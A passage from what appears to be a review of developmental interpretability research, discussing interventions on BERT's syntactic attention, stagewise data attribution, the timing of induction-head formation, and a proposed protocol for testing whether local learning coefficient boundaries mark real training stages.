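During training, some of BERT's attention heads begin to focus on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. The researchers measured this structure by how accurately they could read a sentence's grammar from the attention pattern. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a test in which the model has to score the acceptable sentence in each pair higher than the unacceptable one. They dated the change in each measure with the formula that Kangaslahti and colleagues later used for hidden breakthroughs.

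The loss fell steeply over 20,000 to 30,000 steps. The attention structure appeared abruptly at the start of this fall, and the BLiMP score began to rise soon afterwards. Both changes remained when the researchers used continuous metrics and when they plotted training against the size of the weights instead of the number of steps, so the changes are less likely to have come from the choice of metric or time variable.

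To test the link between the two, they added a term to the loss:

L = L₀ + λ Σ γ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here L₀ is the ordinary loss, and γ(xᵢ, xⱼ) is the largest attention weight between two grammatically related words. A positive λ penalizes attention between such words, and a negative λ rewards it. After 100,000 steps, the average results over three seeds were:

| Treatment | Loss | BLiMP accuracy | GLUE score |
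|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Structure promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Structure suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The researchers trained each model further on GLUE, a collection of language tasks. When they suppressed the structure throughout, neither the structure nor grammatical ability showed a clear jump. This is much better evidence that grammatical ability depends on the structure than the order of the two jumps is, because the researchers controlled the structure.

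Suppressing the structure briefly made it appear earlier and more strongly, while suppressing it for longer delayed and weakened the jump until it disappeared. Under constant suppression, the loss curve had a different break at about step 6,000, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a competing strategy. Lifting the suppression during that transition produced the worst models, so a boundary of this kind may matter for how training should proceed.

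The conclusion that grammar depends on this attention structure is still somewhat too strong. Accuracy on BLiMP fell only from 0.74 to 0.67, while guessing would give 0.5. The penalty also stopped the model from attending freely to words that are useful for reasons other than grammar. Promoting the structure harmed the loss and did not improve grammatical accuracy.

The study also shows that observational comparisons of finished models can miss a link between attention structure and ability. Within each run, the two changed one after the other, but across BERT models trained with different seeds, the strength of the attention structure was not correlated with the models' abilities.

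### Changing the data at different times

An intervention on the data can be more specific, because it can target the examples that one stage is supposed to involve. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, started from a theory of how the effect of a training example should change around a transition. They define the influence of example i on example j as

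−Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ),

where ℓᵢ and ℓⱼ are the losses on the two examples and the covariance is taken over parameters sampled near a checkpoint. A negative influence means that giving more weight to example i should lower the loss on example j.

Suppose the sampled parameters are split between an old solution and a new one, with a share π in the old. The split adds a term to the covariance:

π(1 − π) × (difference in ℓᵢ) × (difference in ℓⱼ).

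The differences are between the average losses under the two solutions. If these differences are 0.4 and 0.6, the term is 0.06 when the parameters are split evenly between the solutions, but about 0.022 when 90% are in one. Lee and colleagues therefore predicted that influence could peak in the middle of a transition and change sign from one stage to the next.

They tested this on a two-layer linear network that learned facts about plants and animals. It first separated animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. The example "dog" helped the network learn about sparrows in the first stage, because both are animals, but hindered it in the second, when the network had to tell mammals from birds. The influence peaked when the network began to learn each new distinction.

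Lee and colleagues ran a more independent test by retraining with single examples removed, either for the whole run or for a short period. The loss changed most when they removed an example during the stage in which its predicted influence peaked.

The experimenters also applied the idea to the induction stage of a language model. When they gave induction data more weight during the critical period, the induction heads formed as early as step 5,000. The same change at other times could delay the heads or prevent them from forming. This is some of the best evidence that a training stage has a sensitive period, because the experimenters chose both the data and when to change its weight.

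The estimated influences are not fully independent of the LLC, because both rely on sampling with a form of SGLD near a checkpoint. The LLC uses the average loss of the samples, and the influence uses how losses vary together across them. If both changed at the same step, a fault in the sampler could be responsible, though such a fault would not affect the retraining results.

Training a second model on restricted data can also help test what a model has learned by a given stage. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) describes transformers that learned linear regression from tasks clustered around one direction. The researchers trained a second model on data from which they had removed every part of the input at right angles to that direction. The normal model performed much like this restricted one early in training and later outperformed it. This suggests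 that the normal model's first solution used only that direction, although similar performance does not prove that the two models worked in the same way.

Other changes to the data determine whether a transition happens at all. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes experiments with synthetic sequences in which in-context learning emerged only if items came in bursts and many classes were rare. When the same content was spread evenly, the models stored the answers in their weights instead.

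None of these experiments changed the degeneracy of a network and then checked whether a stage moved. They show that structure and data can control transitions, but not that degeneracy does. An intermediate version of the study by Hoogland and colleagues was titled *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, but the final title replaces "drives" with "and". The new wording fits the evidence better, since even the intermediate version described the findings as preliminary and left the question of a causal link to future work.

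### Predictions made in advance

A prediction made before the result is known avoids much of the circularity, because researchers cannot choose the boundary or the probe to fit the result. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls the evidence for the LLC "largely retrospective". Researchers have found transitions in LLC curves and matched them to known events after training, but nobody has shown that the LLC can predict a transition before it happens. The survey makes the same criticism of most other early-warning signals.

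Theories of particular transitions have done better. One explains grokking as a competition between a memorizing circuit and a general one. According to the survey, this theory predicted two new phenomena, which experiments then confirmed. In one, called ungrokking, a network that has learned the general rule goes back to memorizing after further training on a smaller dataset.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a similar competition. Its theory concerns how varied the training data must be before a transformer generalizes instead of memorizing. If the outcome depends on which circuit develops faster, slowing the general circuit should raise the amount of variety needed. The researchers lowered that circuit's effective learning rate, and the threshold rose. The experiment moved the boundary between models that memorize and models that generalize,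 but it did not date a stage within a single training run.

The theory also predicts how long one transition takes. When a model learns only from the final prediction in each sequence, the time should grow in proportion to N/log N, where N is the sequence length. Doubling the length from 1,024 to 2,048 would then make the transition take about 1.8 times as long. Muşat and colleagues found that the time grew with the square of the input length in their simplified transformer, so doubling the length would make it take four times as long. The two results do not contradict each other because the set-ups differ, but an experiment could clearly refute predictions this specific. The theory covers simple stochastic gradient descent and one way of representing positions, and its predictions may not hold for the optimizers that most language models use.

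The free energy formula has had one comparable success, predicting the shift from pentagons to hexagons in the toy network's posterior. But that prediction was about Bayesian inference, not ordinary training.

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* suggests that models may have a limited period in which they can switch from ridge regression to memorizing. Weights collapse while the LLC falls, and this collapse could end the period by making further development difficult. If so, preventing the collapse should allow models to memorize larger sets of hidden vectors. This prediction is still open, and the paper describes its evidence as preliminary support and offers other explanations.

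### A protocol for testing boundaries

Truong's study offers a useful model for a stricter test, although he did not study stage boundaries. He developed his design on five pairs of runs, fixed the main choices and then trained ten fresh pairs for his confirmatory experiment. He did not claim the same status for the later analyses that reused the first five pairs. A test of the language model's boundaries could follow the same approach:

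1. **Separate the runs.** Use five runs to develop the method and 20 new ones to test it. Training the new runs would take about 120 GPU-hours. Estimating their LLC curves would take about 40 hours on TPUs with the smaller number of chains that Hoogland and colleagues used for repeat runs.
2. **Fix every choice.** Before the new runs begin, write down the checkpoint schedule, sampler settings, smoothing, time variable and tolerance. Choose one dating rule for each probe and the largest gap that will count as a match.
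3. **Measure blind.** One group places the boundaries without seeing the probes. Another dates the probes without seeing the LLC curves. The list should include probes that nobody expects to change at a boundary, because a method that matches everything is not informative.
4. **Shuffle the boundaries.** Move all the boundaries of a run by the same random amount on a log scale, and return any that pass the end to the beginning. This keeps the spacing between them. Repeat it many times and count how often the shifted boundaries match the probes as well as the real ones do.
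5. **Compare runs in pairs.** In each of ten pairs, check whether the run with the later boundary also has the later probe date. If the two were unrelated, nine or more pairs would agree only about 1.1 percent of the time.
6. **Account for loss and weight size.** Build a placebo that keeps the part of the LLC curve these two can predict and exchanges the rest between runs. The real curves should match the probes better than the placebos do.
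7. **Include a known transition.** In a few additional runs, change the training data abruptly at a chosen step and check whether the method finds it.
8. **Move one stage.** Predict in writing how a boundary will respond to an intervention, then carry it out.

The known transition is important for interpreting a negative result. In his version of this control, Truong added an artificial signal of increasing strength to his descriptors. His test detected it reliably only when it was nearly eight times as strong as the corresponding signal in the real data. A failure to find agreement between boundaries and probes could likewise mean that the test was too weak.

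The induction circuit is the obvious target for the intervention. Researchers could delay it by removing repeated phrases from the training text for a limited period. If the boundary at step 17,000 marks the completion of the circuit, it should move by about as many steps as the circuit does. Starting the intervention at the beginning of training is more informative than starting after step 900, when the boundary at that step should stay in place whatever method was used to locate it. If the early boundary moves as much as the late one, the intervention has probably changed the general pace of learning. If the circuit moves and the late boundary doesn't, the boundary does not mark the circuit's completion, even if the two coincided in the original run.
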